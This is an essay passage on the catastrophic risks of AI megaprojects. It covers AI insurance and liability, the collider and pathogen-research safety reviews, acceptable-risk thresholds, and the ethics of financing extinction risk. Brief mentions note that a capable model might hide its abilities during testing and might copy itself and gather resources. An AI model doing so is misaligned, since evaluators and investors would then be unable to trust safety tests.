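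In other industries, insurers have reduced their customers' liability without reducing the harm. Some cyber insurers hired lawyers who hid damning information about security failures, and some employment insurers taught companies how to avoid lawsuits instead of how to treat staff fairly. Insurers competing for customers may also set premiums too low. Trout thinks strict and clear liability would help, because a company that must pay regardless of fault gains less from clever lawyers. He also finds that insurers can usually price dangers they know about but struggle to price those nobody has thought of, which is a serious weakness when they insure a new kind of AI.

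A judgment-proof company, one that could not pay the damages it owed, has little reason to insure against them. Trout therefore wants governments to require AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer or one that the developers own together. He would not let a developer meet the requirement by insuring through its own subsidiary. Joint ownership would give each developer a reason to watch the others, but it would spread the losses among only a few companies, all of which might be losing customers and investors after the same disaster.

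Little insurance for catastrophic AI incidents exists today. Policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, and some insurers have begun to exclude AI as well. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, may have "sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

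### Which losses have a price

| Mechanism | Business failure | Harm to outsiders | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices and interest on company debt | Yes | Only what the company would have to pay | No |
| Interest rates across the economy | Hardly | Unclear, since fear of a disaster can lower rates | Perhaps, but every borrower pays |
| Liability | No | Up to the company's assets | No |
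| Insurance | Some kinds | Up to about $20 billion | No |

Liability and insurance can't price the risk of extinction because no one would survive to make a claim, and Tan's idea of posting money in advance works only for sums a company can raise. Interest rates could in principle reflect the danger beforehand, but they would rise for all borrowers, not just the developer creating it. If the hypothetical $100 billion project added one in 10,000 to the chance of extinction within a year, a perfectly informed market would raise everyone's interest rate by 0.01 percentage points. A developer that had borrowed the whole sum would pay an extra $10 million in interest, and so would a railway or a hospital group with the same debt. The expected loss to Americans alone would be $340 billion.

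Only a government could charge the developer for that loss. Trout suggests that governments collect premiums for disasters that private insurers won't cover and spend the money on safety. For extinction, this would be a tax, not insurance. For the hypothetical project, the premium would be more than three times the project's cost. If the added risk were one in 10 million, the premium would be $340 million, which the developer could easily afford. Ordinary insurers correct their premiums as claims come in, but a government that set this one too low could not raise it after an extinction.

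## How particle colliders and pathogen research were assessed for catastrophe

Governments have had to judge the catastrophic risks of scientific projects they funded before. In 1999 and 2008, physicists considered whether new particle colliders could destroy the Earth. Since 2014, the US government has repeatedly changed its rules on funding research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Each time, someone had to decide whether the risk of a disaster that had never happened was a good enough reason to refuse funding.

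### Compton's three in a million

Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion might start a chain reaction that burned up the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, reportedly said he would have stopped if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. At today's population, a risk of three in a million amounts to about 25,000 expected deaths.

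The figure comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in a magazine in 1959. The theoretical physicist Adrian Kent examined its history in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003). The Los Alamos scientists argued in their analysis that it was unreasonable to expect a runaway reaction, but they gave no probability and no basis for calculating one. Hans Bethe, who had helped with the theory, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Compton never corrected Buck's account, so Kent thinks he probably did say it. The interview is fair evidence of what one scientist considered acceptable in wartime, but not of how large the risk was.

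### How a collider might destroy the Earth

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory near New York, smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. In 1999, an article in *Scientific American* led readers to ask whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but he mentioned another speculative danger, and journalists began to call, according to Johnson's *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review three possible disasters:

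- **Black hole:** a tiny black hole swallows the matter around it and keeps growing.
- **Vacuum decay:** empty space drops into a lower-energy state, and the change spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches.
- **Strangelet:** a speck of hypothetical "strange matter" converts each atomic nucleus it touches until the whole planet has become strange matter.

In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues concluded that established physics ruled out all three scenarios. Strangelets, which are small lumps of strange matter, would be dangerous only if strange matter was stable, the strangelets lasted long enough and had a negative charge, and the collider could make them. The reviewers considered each condition unlikely.

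CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, commissioned a similar review before it started the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) considered the same three disasters and added magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles that might break down the protons and neutrons in ordinary matter. They found no basis for concern about any of the four and gave no probabilities.

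### What cosmic rays show

Cosmic rays are particles from space that have been hitting planets and stars for billions of years, some with far more energy than any collider can produce. If N such collisions have caused no disaster, the chance of disaster per collision is unlikely to be much above 1/N. A collider that makes n similar collisions therefore has a risk of at most about n/N, or about 3n/N if the limit must hold with 95% confidence.

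The LHC's two main detectors expected about 2 × 10¹⁷ proton collisions between them. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least as much energy have hit the Earth, so nature has already run the whole LHC programme here about 100,000 times. Larger targets give a lower ceiling:

| Where cosmic rays have struck | LHC programmes completed by nature | Rough ceiling on the LHC's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
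| Sun | 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |
| Stars in the visible universe | 10³¹ | 1 in 10³¹ |

These upper limits hold only if natural collisions are a fair substitute for artificial ones. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever it creates moves at high speed and may pass straight through the Earth, whereas two beams that collide head-on can create something slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues therefore also looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. If cosmic rays could make dangerous black holes, these stars would have disappeared long ago.

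Strangelets were harder to rule out this way. Jaffe and colleagues used the survival of the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it, as evidence. A group connected with CERN instead used the rate at which stars explode, in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999). If collisions in space produced dangerous strangelets, new stars would sweep them up and explode, and astronomers would see more explosions than they do.

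Each group found a gap in the other's argument. The Moon's survival did not rule out strangelets that formed only at rest and only in collisions between gold nuclei. Strangelets that decayed after a fraction of a second would never reach a star, but might last long enough to do harm in a laboratory. Both groups thought such strangelets very unlikely, but they could set an upper limit on the risk from the evidence only by making assumptions about a substance nobody had ever seen.

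### From 2 in 100 million to 120 deaths

Dar's group put the risk from ten years of RHIC at no more than 2 in 100 million and called this limit safe. Kent multiplied it by the world's population at the time:

0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths

Kent argued that the US government would never have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. People usually dislike gambling with large losses, so a small chance of killing everyone should count as at least as bad as a certain loss equal to the expected number of deaths. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the population, but governments routinely do this when they value safety measures.

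The same calculation for the other published ceilings gives:

| Evidence and assumptions | Ceiling for ten years of RHIC | Expected deaths at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, least cautious | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Exploding stars, fast destruction | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Exploding stars, destruction over up to a billion years | 2 in 1 million | 12,000 |
| Moon, more cautious | 2 in 1 million | 12,000 |
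| Moon, most cautious | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

These figures are ceilings on the expected deaths from RHIC, not estimates of them. The true risk may be zero, and Kent agrees that it is zero if current theory is right. He objects to physicists calling a ceiling reassuring without asking what it would mean if the risk were really that high. In the first version of their review, Jaffe's group put their highest ceiling at about 1 in 10,000, or 600,000 expected deaths, and wrote that it left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar's group wrote that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as their own ceiling, a run that long would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

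After Kent complained, Jaffe's group removed the reassuring phrase and wrote that it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the government had approved RHIC partly based on the original version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again. The group said its case rested mainly on theory and did not need the cosmic-ray ceilings. Kent thought that position might be defensible, but the public had first heard a different one.

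### How small a risk would be small enough

Kent wanted scientists and the public to agree on a limit before anyone proposed a risky experiment. He took one possible limit from British policy on nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the risk of serious harm to the few people most exposed below one in a million a year. If killing about five people is acceptable only below that probability, killing six billion should be acceptable only below about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year. Kent also supposed that humanity might last another billion years with about ten billion people alive at any time. Counting those future lives lowers the limit to 1 in 10²².

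Some people involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN preferred an "asteroid test", which allows an artificial risk if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid. Kent replied that the existence of a natural danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one. A company that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more die of old age.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) suggested a limit on the risk from AI itself. He proposed the rate of serious accidents on airline flights, roughly one in ten million, as a very crude maximum for a technology that could end the human species.

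| Proposed limit | Probability of extinction | Expected deaths today |
|---|---|---|
| Compton, as reported | 3 in 1 million | 25,000 |
| Price, from aviation | 1 in 10 million | 830 |
| Asteroid test | 1 in 1 billion a year | 8 a year |
| Kent, from nuclear waste policy | 1 in 10¹⁵ a year | Almost none |

Applying Price's limit to AI requires choosing what to count as one event. A flight is a single event, but an AI programme may include dozens of models and millions of uses. If every new model counted as a flight and companies released 100 a year, the total risk could reach 1 in 100,000 a year without any company exceeding the limit.

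All of these limits are far below the forecasts for AI. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 is more than 1,000 times Compton's figure. The limits are also far below the 4.9% that Jones's planner would accept for faster growth, because Jones weighs the danger against benefits for everyone, while Kent based his limits on the danger alone. Kent admits that an experiment's benefits might justify a risk, since a discovery could save many lives, but its supporters would then have to argue that the risk is worth taking, not that it is negligible. The same applies to an AI company that advertises future cures after warning of extinction in its prospectus.

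### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

A very low probability is only as good as the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the full risk as

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A scientific report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe (X) if its own safety argument is sound (A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that the chance of catastrophe would then be one in 1,000. The two parts are

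- argument sound: 0.000000001 × 0.999, or about one in a billion
- argument flawed: 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million

The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote the LHC report, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Nobody's reasoning is reliable enough to support a probability that low.

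Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers have flaws serious enough that journals would retract them if they examined all papers as closely as the leading journals do. They counted about 30 steps in the argument from exploding stars. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong.

In 2005, after RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument that it was safe. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody could be alive to observe a destroyed Earth. People would therefore find their planet intact even if most planets had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year.

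Ord and colleagues then applied their formula to the LHC. If society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good basis for assuming it was that low, but they had no good basis for a higher number either. A flaw in a safety argument doesn't make disaster likely. Tegmark and Bostrom's correction, for instance, did not overturn the conclusion. If the chance of disaster given a flaw were one in a million, the expected death toll from a flaw in the LHC's safety argument would be less than one. The formula therefore gives more support to the claim that a tiny published probability can't settle whether the LHC was safe than to the claim that it was too dangerous.

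Several separate arguments give better protection than one argument held with high confidence. For a black hole made at the LHC to be dangerous, it would have to survive although theory predicts it would evaporate, lose its electric charge although theory predicts it could not, and leave dense stars unharmed. If each argument had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. In practice the arguments share some physics, so the chance is higher.

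The formula makes little difference to forecasts of AI risk that are already several percent, but it matters far more when a developer claims that a system is safe. Suppose a company puts the chance of catastrophe from a new model at one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that its analysis is flawed, and a 5% chance of catastrophe in that case, the overall chance is about one in 2,000. An investor should therefore spend less time on the company's number than on finding out who has checked the analysis for mistakes.

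### US funding for dangerous pathogen research

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter a pathogen in ways that make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. They hope to predict how viruses will evolve and to prepare vaccines, but an accident could start a pandemic. The US government has controlled this work mainly by deciding which studies to fund.

In October 2014, the government paused new funding for such research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and asked scientists already doing it to stop voluntarily. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing proposals individually. Reviewers could recommend a grant only if it met eight criteria:

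- Independent experts had found the research scientifically sound.
- The pathogen could credibly cause a future human pandemic.
- The potential benefits to society justified the risks.
- No safer method could answer the same question equally well.
- The scientists and their institution could do the work safely and securely.
- They would communicate the results responsibly.
- The type of funding allowed continuing federal oversight.
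- The research was ethically justifiable.

The framework set no maximum acceptable probability of a pandemic, but it required applicants to look for a safer way to get the same benefit. An investor could ask the same of an AI project that promises cures.

A broader policy, issued in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. President Trump signed an executive order the day before, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, withdrew its plans for carrying out the policy. NIH ended support for dangerous gain-of-function projects in certain foreign countries and suspended the rest, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine. The order called for new rules within months, but Reason (2025) reported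 that September that the deadlines had passed with no new rules.

The new *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July 2026, forbids federal funding for research that aims to make a pathogen more harmful in any of seven ways, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if serious harm to society could follow. For research that might fall into this category, the scientist and a committee at their institution must assess the risks and benefits. A single federal review body, whose members must have no conflicts of interest, then makes a recommendation, and the funding agency decides. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years.

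The policy gave agencies until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to publish detailed guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept flagged projects on hold until both were in place.

The policy still has no numerical limit, and it treats unlikely disasters very differently than the collider reviews did. Research counts as having the potential for a dangerous result only if experts would expect that result with "non-trivial likelihood". Outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely don't count, so a strangelet disaster would not have met this standard, however many people it might have killed.

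Refusing to fund research can also lead to deaths. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. One of the society's officers said the government should pay for safer laboratories and better training instead. The rules exempt the development of essential medical products, but how much research they stop will depend on how reviewers interpret the seven categories.

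The biggest gap in the ban is privately funded research. Institutions that receive federal life-science funding must report any dangerous research that others pay for, but the U.S. Government says it would need a new law to stop all such research. The ban also mostly excludes purely computational work, including the use of software to design new biological agents.

### Who can refuse the money

| | Colliders | Pathogen research since July 2026 | AI megaprojects |
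|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the danger | Physicists chosen by the laboratory | The institution, then a federal body | The company and any evaluators it admits |
| Are the reviewers independent? | Only partly | Federal reviewers must have no conflicts of interest | Evaluators rely on the company for access |
| Does nature bound the risk? | Yes, through cosmic rays | Only partly | No |
| Who can refuse the money | The governments that pay | Federal agencies, for federal money | Each investor or lender, for its own money |

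The experts who reviewed collider safety had a stake in the outcome. Johnson recounts that Robert Jaffe, one of the four reviewers at Brookhaven, called the safety question "absurd" and said the director had taken it up partly to protect the laboratory's reputation. Four of the five scientists who wrote the 2008 LHC report worked at CERN. People who understood the physics and had no connection with colliders would have been hard to find, but laboratories could have asked outsiders to judge what risk was acceptable, since that isn't a question about physics. Ord and colleagues suggest asking one team to assess the risk and another to attack its reasoning.

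Johnson found that US courts could do little to stop a government laboratory, because the law generally protects agencies' decisions about acceptable risk from lawsuits. He wants judges to be able to review those decisions. He notes that federal regulators often step in when a private company creates a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person, while the Department of Energy started the RHIC collider after a review that put the chance of killing everyone at no more than 1 in 10,000.

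At least someone was clearly responsible for approving RHIC. Price wrote in 2023 that AI had no institution with the authority to assess warnings of catastrophe. Companies have since given outside evaluators access, but the evaluators study models that investors have already paid for, and they can't withhold the next loan. A bank that reviews the project can withhold only its own loan. The pathogen rules work because one government funds much of the research, and they are weakest where funding is private, as most AI funding is.

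AI also has no natural precedent comparable to cosmic rays. Pathogen researchers can learn from smaller events, such as natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, although no natural outbreak matches a deliberately altered virus. Earlier AI models are a poor substitute for such evidence because the danger people fear grows with capability. Physicists, by contrast, expected strangelets to be less likely at higher energies, so each collider that ran safely was good evidence about the next.

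The cautious start proposed for colliders would be easier to copy. Ellis and colleagues planned to use the LHC's first thousand heavy-ion collisions to check an assumption behind their safety argument, and Kent had suggested a similar approach for RHIC. An investor could likewise release money in stages, funding the next only after independent tests of the last. The tests would need to come before most of the spending, since Tan's model suggests that a developer with little left to pay has a strong incentive to launch.

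## Whether investors may finance a risk to people who have not agreed to it

A government that pays for a particle collider answers to at least some of the people it puts at risk. A private investor in AI answers only to clients or shareholders, although the danger would reach everyone. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argues that companies act wrongly when they build ever more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it won't kill everyone. His argument is about AI developers, but it also matters for investors, because whether they may pay for a project depends first on whether anyone may carry it out.

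### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with their two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether to try jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four of them. Any sane passenger would refuse. For someone with 40 years left to live, a 1% risk of death reduces life expectancy by about 146 days.

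Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was deciding in August 2025 whether OpenAI should release GPT-5. He sees three differences, each of which he thinks gives Altman more reason for restraint. The first is that nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that a new model causes a catastrophe. The second is that the lives of eight billion people are at stake, rather than the lives of four people. The third is that Altman asked few or none of the people he might be endangering, whereas the driver at least asks his passengers.

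The lack of permission matters more than the unknown probability or the larger stakes. An unknown probability could be far below 1%, so it calls for restraint only if developers must prove that their systems are safe, as Häggström believes. The larger stakes also include larger benefits. Häggström admits that GPT-5 might do vastly more good than saving someone five minutes, and a risk that is absurd for a trivial gain may be reasonable for a large one.

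OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, and no catastrophe followed. This is little evidence that the decision was right, since even a release with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe would cause none 99 times in 100.

Häggström finds a precedent in the first atomic test. The test took place in July 1945, but a 1946 Los Alamos report on whether it could ignite the atmosphere still called further work "highly desirable". OpenAI also released GPT-4 in 2023 with a technical report that judged the model probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but said that more research was needed.

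### How much risk Häggström would accept

Häggström doesn't ask for zero risk. He wouldn't object to a driving manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal accident, because crossing a street is far more dangerous. Crossing a street could even set off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start the First World War.

A one-in-a-million risk of extinction comes to 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström considers a lot for one product. But he doesn't treat this number as decisive, because philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. This problem gets worse if future people count, since Bostrom once estimated, on conservative assumptions, that 10¹⁶ more people could live on Earth, and the same risk would then mean ten billion expected deaths. Häggström sees some merit in counting them but considers it an impractical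 detour, because he thinks AI could kill people alive today within a few years.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. He argues that other dangers threaten humanity anyway and that AI might prevent them. Häggström doesn't give a figure for the acceptable risk, but he thinks it is far below the present risk, which he puts well above 10%. He wants developers to prove before release that the risk is small, and he doubts that their tests can prove it. No finite set of tests covers every situation that may arise when a model is used, and a capable model might hide its abilities during testing. An investor who relies on a company's test results has the same two problems.

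Like Price's aviation limit, a Faust parameter doesn't limit the total risk if people apply it to one model at a time. Häggström points out that if each new model from every company carried a 2% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. The risks from funding rounds accumulate in the same way, so an investor can't judge each round as if it were the only one.

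### One gamble under four rules

Suppose an AI system has a 95% chance of giving everyone 40 more years of healthy life and a 5% chance of killing everyone immediately. The average person has about 40 years left, so the AI raises average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 76 (95% of 80). The expected number of deaths is 415 million (5% of 8.3 billion people).

People who want to maximise the expected benefit to everyone now alive would accept this gamble at any risk below 50%. If they also counted 10¹⁶ future people, they would refuse unless the AI reduced the risk of extinction from other causes by about as much as it added. A 5% chance of losing those future people is an expected loss of 500 trillion lives, which 40 more years for 8.3 billion people can't make up for. Counting artificial minds as well could lead them to accept the gamble again. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion*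 (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies, who want to maximise total wellbeing, imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it.

A different rule requires that each person's own prospects improve. It comes from contractualism, the philosopher T.M. Scanlon's theory that an action is wrong if it breaks principles nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only because of what it does to them personally, so small benefits to many people can't add up to outweigh a grave harm to one. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, describes a dispute over when people make these objections. Ex ante contractualists consider everyone's prospects beforehand and give less weight to less likely harms, while ex post contractualists consider the harms people end up suffering and count them in full.

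The philosopher Johann Frick supports the ex ante view with an example about vaccines. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves them all but leaves each child with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. The second vaccine seems to be the right choice, and it gives every child better prospects. Ex post contractualists seem forced to choose the first, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. By the same reasoning, they would have to forbid aviation and bridge building.

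But improving everyone's prospects doesn't always justify imposing a risk. Suppose a government picks a few people at random and forces them to undergo dangerous medical experiments. Before anyone is picked, this policy could improve everyone's prospects, since each person would probably benefit from the discoveries and avoid the experiments. Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view because of such cases, though he later adopted it.

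The medical experiments make some people suffer so that others can benefit, whereas in the extinction gamble everyone lives or dies together. The gamble is more like a single patient choosing a risky operation, so the argument from better prospects is stronger here. However, the patient chooses for herself, while a developer and its investors would be choosing for everyone. Suikkanen's own version of contractualism also lets people object to the risks they have had to live under, so they could have a complaint even if the AI turned out to be safe.

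The gamble passes the ex ante test only if the benefits reach everyone. Someone with 40 years left needs at least 2.1 extra years from a successful AI to make up for the 5% risk of death. A person who can't get the treatment is worse off, even if an investor profits. Scanlon's theory might still allow the gamble, because people can't reasonably reject a principle if every alternative would burden someone else much more. A patient with one year to live would gain about 38 years of life expectancy, while the person without access would lose two.

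### Consent and outright bans

If everyone has to consent, one refusal is enough to stop the gamble. If one person in a million refused, that would be 8,300 people. Häggström accepts that giving everyone a veto would bring technological progress to a halt. But he cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that anything less than a veto isn't informed consent, because people can't opt out.

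Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, which he thinks would require well-informed voters and elections where AI risk is a central issue. In *Full speed ahead!* he calls for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. A vote would be much better than no vote, but the people who were outvoted would still not have consented, and children and future generations could not take part. Nobody can hold a worldwide vote at present, so the closest an investor could come is to ask whether elected legislatures have considered the danger and allowed the project.

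Some people would forbid gambles with extinction. A post on the forum LessWrong, *On extinction risk over time and AI*, compares them to playing Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a round. If a good enough reason justifies the risk once, other good reasons will justify it again, until humanity dies out. With a 5% risk each time, extinction becomes more likely than survival after 14 gambles. The post allows the gamble only when AI lowers the total risk of extinction or when the alternative is a fate worse than extinction.

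This argument doesn't show that the limit has to be zero. If people accepted a 5% risk once and halved the limit each time after that, the total risk would never reach 10%. A commenter on the post also pointed out that an AI developer promises more than a prize for surviving one round. If a successful AI made humanity safe for good, there would be no later rounds. An investor would need strong evidence for such a promise, because people could use it to excuse almost any risk.

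Others object to the kind of harm involved. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes that it is wrong to risk a harm greater than anyone could realistically repair. Extinction would be such a harm, since nobody would be left to repair it. But a single death can't be repaired either, so the principle would forbid driving unless it applied only to risks above some minimum probability.

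A right not to be put at risk without consent would seem to forbid almost every action, which philosophers call the paralysis problem. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two possible solutions. The right could cover only risks above some threshold, or people could be allowed to infringe it if they pay compensation. The paper finds serious practical problems with both and concludes that the right seems to fail unless someone can explain where the threshold lies. Only the threshold could work for extinction, because no victims would remain to compensate.

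| Rule | 5% risk, everyone gains 40 years | 5% risk, half of humanity gains nothing | One-in-a-billion risk, everyone gains 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected benefit to the living | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Maximise it for 10¹⁶ future people too | Forbid | Forbid | Allow |
| Each person's prospects must improve | Allow | Forbid | Allow |
| Everyone must consent | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |
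| A majority must consent | Depends on the vote | Depends on the vote | Depends on the vote |
| Never add to the risk of extinction | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |

### Everyday risks and the cost of delay

Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people who object to AI because it endangers others are hypocritical, since they also endanger others when they drive, or when they go outside and might catch and spread a disease. Decker is right that imposing some risk on others isn't enough to make an action wrong. But the size of the risk matters too, and a 5% risk is enormously higher than the risk one careful driver imposes on a pedestrian. Drivers also face the same danger from one another, and the survivors of an accident can sue or change the traffic laws.

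Waiting also means that people die whom AI could have saved, as Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. But even if AI could prevent every death, a delay would have to last 6.7 years before as many people died as the 415 million expected to die from taking the 5% risk. A shorter delay that removed the risk entirely would therefore save lives. People who are dying of old age haven't consented to a delay, but neither developers nor investors caused them to age. Anyone who thinks that killing people is worse than failing to save them would accept a longer delay.

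### From the builder to the financier

Suppose the taxi driver has run out of fuel and asks a bystander for $20 to fuel the jump, promising to pay back $25 if the car lands safely. If the jump is wrong, a bystander who knowingly pays for it is complicit, meaning partly responsible for a wrong that someone else commits. The bystander's willingness to risk $20 doesn't mean the passengers have agreed to the jump. Likewise, investors' willingness to risk their money doesn't mean everyone else has agreed to the risk from AI.

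Suppose a second bystander will pay if the first one refuses. The first can then say that refusing would save nobody, but if both bystanders use this excuse, the car jumps and neither accepts any blame. Häggström thinks AI companies reason this way about their competitors, and he replies that explaining someone's behaviour doesn't automatically excuse it. He compares companies that follow this logic and their commercial incentives to players who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but if both do, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

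Someone who thinks it is wrong to take part in a harmful project will reject the excuse that others would have provided the money, even when it is true, but someone who cares only about consequences has to accept it if others would have replaced very nearly all the money. The hypothetical $100 billion project adds one in 10,000 to the chance of extinction, or 830,000 expected deaths. If the danger is proportional to spending, an investor who provides $1 billion accounts for 8,300 of those deaths. Even if others would have replaced 95% of that investor's money, the investment still adds 415 expected deaths.

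At $10 million per expected death, 415 deaths come to about $4.2 billion. The investor gains $120 million by earning 20% instead of 8%. That gain exceeds the harm only if others would replace more than about 97% of the money if the investor stayed out. This comparison leaves out the benefits to customers, which could be large, and it depends on the invented probability. If the project added only one in ten million to the chance of extinction, the harm would be $83 million even if nobody replaced the money, less than the investor's gain.

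### What one purchase of shares changes

Most people who invest in AI companies buy shares that already exist. Their money goes to the previous owner. The company benefits only if the purchase raises the share price, because a higher price helps it raise money on better terms.

*The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) estimates how much a company's cost of capital rises when investors avoid its shares for ethical reasons. The share price has to fall far enough to attract other buyers, who then expect a higher return. The effect depends on how much money the ethical investors control, how many companies they avoid, and how closely those companies' shares move with the rest of the market. If the shares move closely with the market, a small drop in price is enough to persuade other investors to swap some of their other shares for them.

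In the United States, socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies. Berk and van Binsbergen calculate that this raises the cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. They think socially conscious investors would need to hold more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect. Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies* gives an earlier estimate of 0.35 basis points, or 8 basis points if a trade group's generous count of these investors is right.

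For a $100 billion project, 0.44 basis points is $4.4 million a year, the combined effect of all the ethical investors. If the stock market is worth $60 trillion and the effect is proportional to the money involved, an investor with a $100,000 portfolio who joined them would add about 37 cents a year to the project's costs.

There is evidence of a larger effect. Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022) cites a 2019 study of ESG scores, which rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters. A drop of one standard deviation in a company's ESG characteristics was associated with an expected return 13 basis points a month higher, or about 1.6 percentage points a year. That is more than 300 times Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate. But investors might demand higher returns from low-scoring companies because they fear lawsuits or new regulations,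 rather than because they disapprove of the companies.

Berk and van Binsbergen also found that companies' share prices and cost of capital hardly changed when they joined or left the index that the largest social index fund tracks. This is better evidence about ethical buying and selling, but the result could differ for AI because a handful of AI companies may have fewer close substitutes than a broad group of ordinary companies. Avoiding their shares would then be more effective, though one small investor would still have almost no effect.

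In a funding round, by contrast, the company issues new shares and keeps the money. Berk and van Binsbergen still expect a refusal to change little if the project is profitable, because plenty of other investors will fund it instead. They think ethical investors achieve more by funding useful projects that would otherwise lose money, or by buying shares and voting them. Their reasoning fits a famous company with more offers of money than it needs. But a new company in its first funding round may have few backers, and a respected investor can attract staff and further money, so a refusal could matter much more.

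On LessWrong, a participant in *Ethical AI investments?* said that unless people invest a very large amount, they can reasonably round the effect of their choices to zero. Another replied that it is fair to criticise people for contributing to a problem, even if they could have contributed more. A better estimate of the 37 cents could not settle this recurring disagreement about complicity, because the second participant objects to taking part at all.

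### Investing in order to donate

If buying existing shares does almost no harm, an investor might do more good by holding them and giving the profits to AI safety work. A LessWrong user suggested this in *Should I divest from AI*, noting that safety work receives comparatively little money. Another participant cited the economist Jim Miller's argument that selling the shares does little good, because profit-seeking buyers will push the price back up.

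The shares may also provide money when donors need it most, because rapid AI progress would make the danger more urgent and probably raise the share price. Investors call this mission hedging. A commenter on *Which stocks or ETFs should you invest in*, a March 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that holding shares in big technology companies makes sense if safety work is likely to be more short of money than the companies are.

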